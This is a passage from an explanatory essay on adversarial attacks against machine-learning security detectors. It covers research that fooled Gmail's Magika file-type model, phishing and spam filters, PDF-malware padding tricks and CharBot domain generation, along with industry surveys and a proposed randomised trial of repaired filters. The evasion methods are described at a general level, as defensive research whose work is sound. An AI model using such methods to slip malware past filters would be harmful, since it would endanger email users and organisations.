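Both papers test the detector on its own. Antivirus products usually combine several methods, including some that monitor a program as it runs, so an attacker who evades one detector may still fail.

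### A weak component in Gmail

A search on a system in use can also reveal that one weak component lets attackers avoid the stronger ones. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail scans attachments. Running every scanner on every file would take too much computing power, so Gmail first identifies the file's type and then sends it to a suitable scanner. One of the tools it uses to identify types is Magika, a neural network that Google has released publicly. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't built for PDFs.

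The researchers, most of them at Google, had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to themselves. Gmail used the same weights as the public version of Magika, so the researchers could attack the model with gradients. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90% of the time, and they confirmed that some malicious files passed through the whole system. Magika's developers had warned that they had not designed it to resist attacks, but Gmail had adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools.

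Nasr and colleagues then developed a more robust version, and Google deployed it in Gmail. Even a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This figure assumes that the defender keeps a few details of the deployed model secret, whereas the attack on the old version used its exact weights. The byte count is also only a rough measure of difficulty, and the researchers use it mainly to compare defences. They argue that the aim should be to make the component strong enough not to be the weakest part of the system.

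### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore see little reason to invest in defences against optimised attacks. They began with a public database of AI incidents and found none that anyone had traced to adversarial examples.

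Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages, which experts had to review by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small sample of the others, they found tricks that have been around for decades.

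The second case, Facebook's spam detection, suggests why a gradient attack may not be worth the effort. The system mixes machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also responds after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked.

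The third case was a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, but a count of queries leaves out the human effort behind each solution. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three of them gave any cost in money.

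Two later papers make a similar argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't see gradients or easily send queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits there. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them.

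The evidence shows that simple tricks are common, but not that optimised attacks are rare. The phishing study looked at pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the 9,000 would not include a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence. An incident database has the same weakness, because someone has to notice an attack and work out how the attacker did it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a conference talk, where they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

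Attackers will choose whichever method takes the least effort, and the easiest method can change. Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where fooling a small public network was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Coding agents that can write attacks, like those tested in *AutoAdvExBench*, reduce the expertise required and could make gradient attacks attractive to more people.

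### Searching for cheap tricks

A phisher who edits a page by hand until it gets past the filter is carrying out an evasion attack, just like one who uses PGD. The findings by Apruzzese and colleagues are therefore a reason for developers to change what they search for, but only a weak reason not to search. Developers can add the tricks they see in practice to the edits that a black-box search tries.

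Fleury, Dubrunquez and Alouani (2021), in *PDF-Malware*, noticed that the malicious PDFs in their data contained little apart from the harmful code, so they added empty objects to these files to make them resemble ordinary documents. Their neural network missed more than 98% of the altered files. Capping each feature's value at 1 blocked this attack completely. They found the attack without using gradients, and it pointed directly to the fix, although other attacks may get around the cap.

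Finding an evasion attack doesn't always lead to a fix. Li describes CharBot, which generates domain names for malware by making small random changes to real ones, without any knowledge of the detector. Even after retraining on CharBot's names, the best classifier tested caught only about 55% of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A slightly misspelt name may contain too little information to show whether its owner is malicious, in which case the developer needs other evidence, such as who registered the domain and when.

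The larger problem is that nobody can list every trick in advance. Most of the uncertain phishing pages differed from anything in the training data, and a search that makes small changes to known pages would not produce them. Developers can partly make up for this by starting new searches from the pages that experts review. There are thousands of these a month, and real attackers have already tried them.

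### How many firms search

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a model developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations that used machine learning (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020). Three said they secured their machine-learning systems against attacks, 22 said they did not, and three gave no satisfactory answer. Securing a system can mean many things, so fewer than three may have searched for adversarial examples.

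The interviews suggest several obstacles:

- Ordinary attacks seemed more urgent. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models look "futuristic".
- Few people knew how to do it. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the field, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.
- Many expected someone else to have done the work. Security analysts often assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already safe against attacks, and some firms that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle the problem.
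- Other attacks worried them more. Ten organisations said poisoning would affect them most, and only two said adversarial examples.

The sample was small, excluded start-ups and came mostly from the US and Europe. It also leaned towards fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, so firms in general may have been doing even less.

Attitudes had changed little by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a research seminar that year where Kathrin Grosse presented an extensive survey of practitioners. Many of those surveyed saw no reason to defend their models, and people from industry at the seminar repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Neither source shows how many firms run adversarial searches today. The interviews are six years old, and the EU's coming requirements for high-risk systems give some firms a new reason to start.

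Better tools would remove part of the difficulty. Kumar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial tests to the automatic checks that software already goes through before release. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) calls for development environments in which programmers can debug and test models as they do other software. Even with these tools, a firm that already loses money to ordinary phishing would need evidence that a search for adversarial examples would prevent further losses before giving it priority.

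### Has searching reduced attacks in the field?

No study appears to have shown that searching for adversarial examples before release reduces the number of successful attacks on a system in use. The Gmail work comes closest, because it found a fault in a real product and Google deployed a repair. But the search took place after release, and the published success rates come from the researchers' own attacks. The repair made the component harder to fool, but the rates do not measure whether fewer malicious files now reach Gmail users. If real attackers had never exploited the fault, the repair may have stopped no attacks so far, though it could still prevent future ones.

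Comparing the number of attacks before and after a repair would also fail to show whether the repair helped, because attackers constantly change their methods. A large email provider could instead run a randomised comparison of three versions of its filter, all built from the same data. The first would be the ordinary version, the second would include repairs based on an adversarial search, and the third would receive the same amount of extra training on ordinary files. The third is needed because any extra work might improve a filter, even without a search.

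The provider would randomly assign customer organisations to the three versions and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Assigning whole organisations makes it harder for an attacker to learn from one version while attacking another within the same company. The provider would also need a separate way to find malware that the filter missed, such as rescanning stored attachments weeks later and having experts check a random sample. It should also count false alarms, since a filter can always stop more attacks by blocking more attachments overall.

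Suppose the ordinary filter misses 1% of malicious files and the repair reduces this to 0.8%. The provider would need about 35,000 malicious files for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more in practice, because attackers send many near-identical files, which don't count as independent cases. Finding enough files should still not be a problem. Nasr and colleagues note that Cisco reports blocking 9 million malicious emails an hour.

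This isn't possible with cars, because confirmed attacks on them are too rare to count. A manufacturer could instead repeat the road test by Wang and colleagues on the same model of car with both the old and the repaired software. It would test hidden and forged signs, using attacks that it had not used in the repair. This would show whether the repair works on a real vehicle, but not whether anyone would have attacked the vehicle without the repair.
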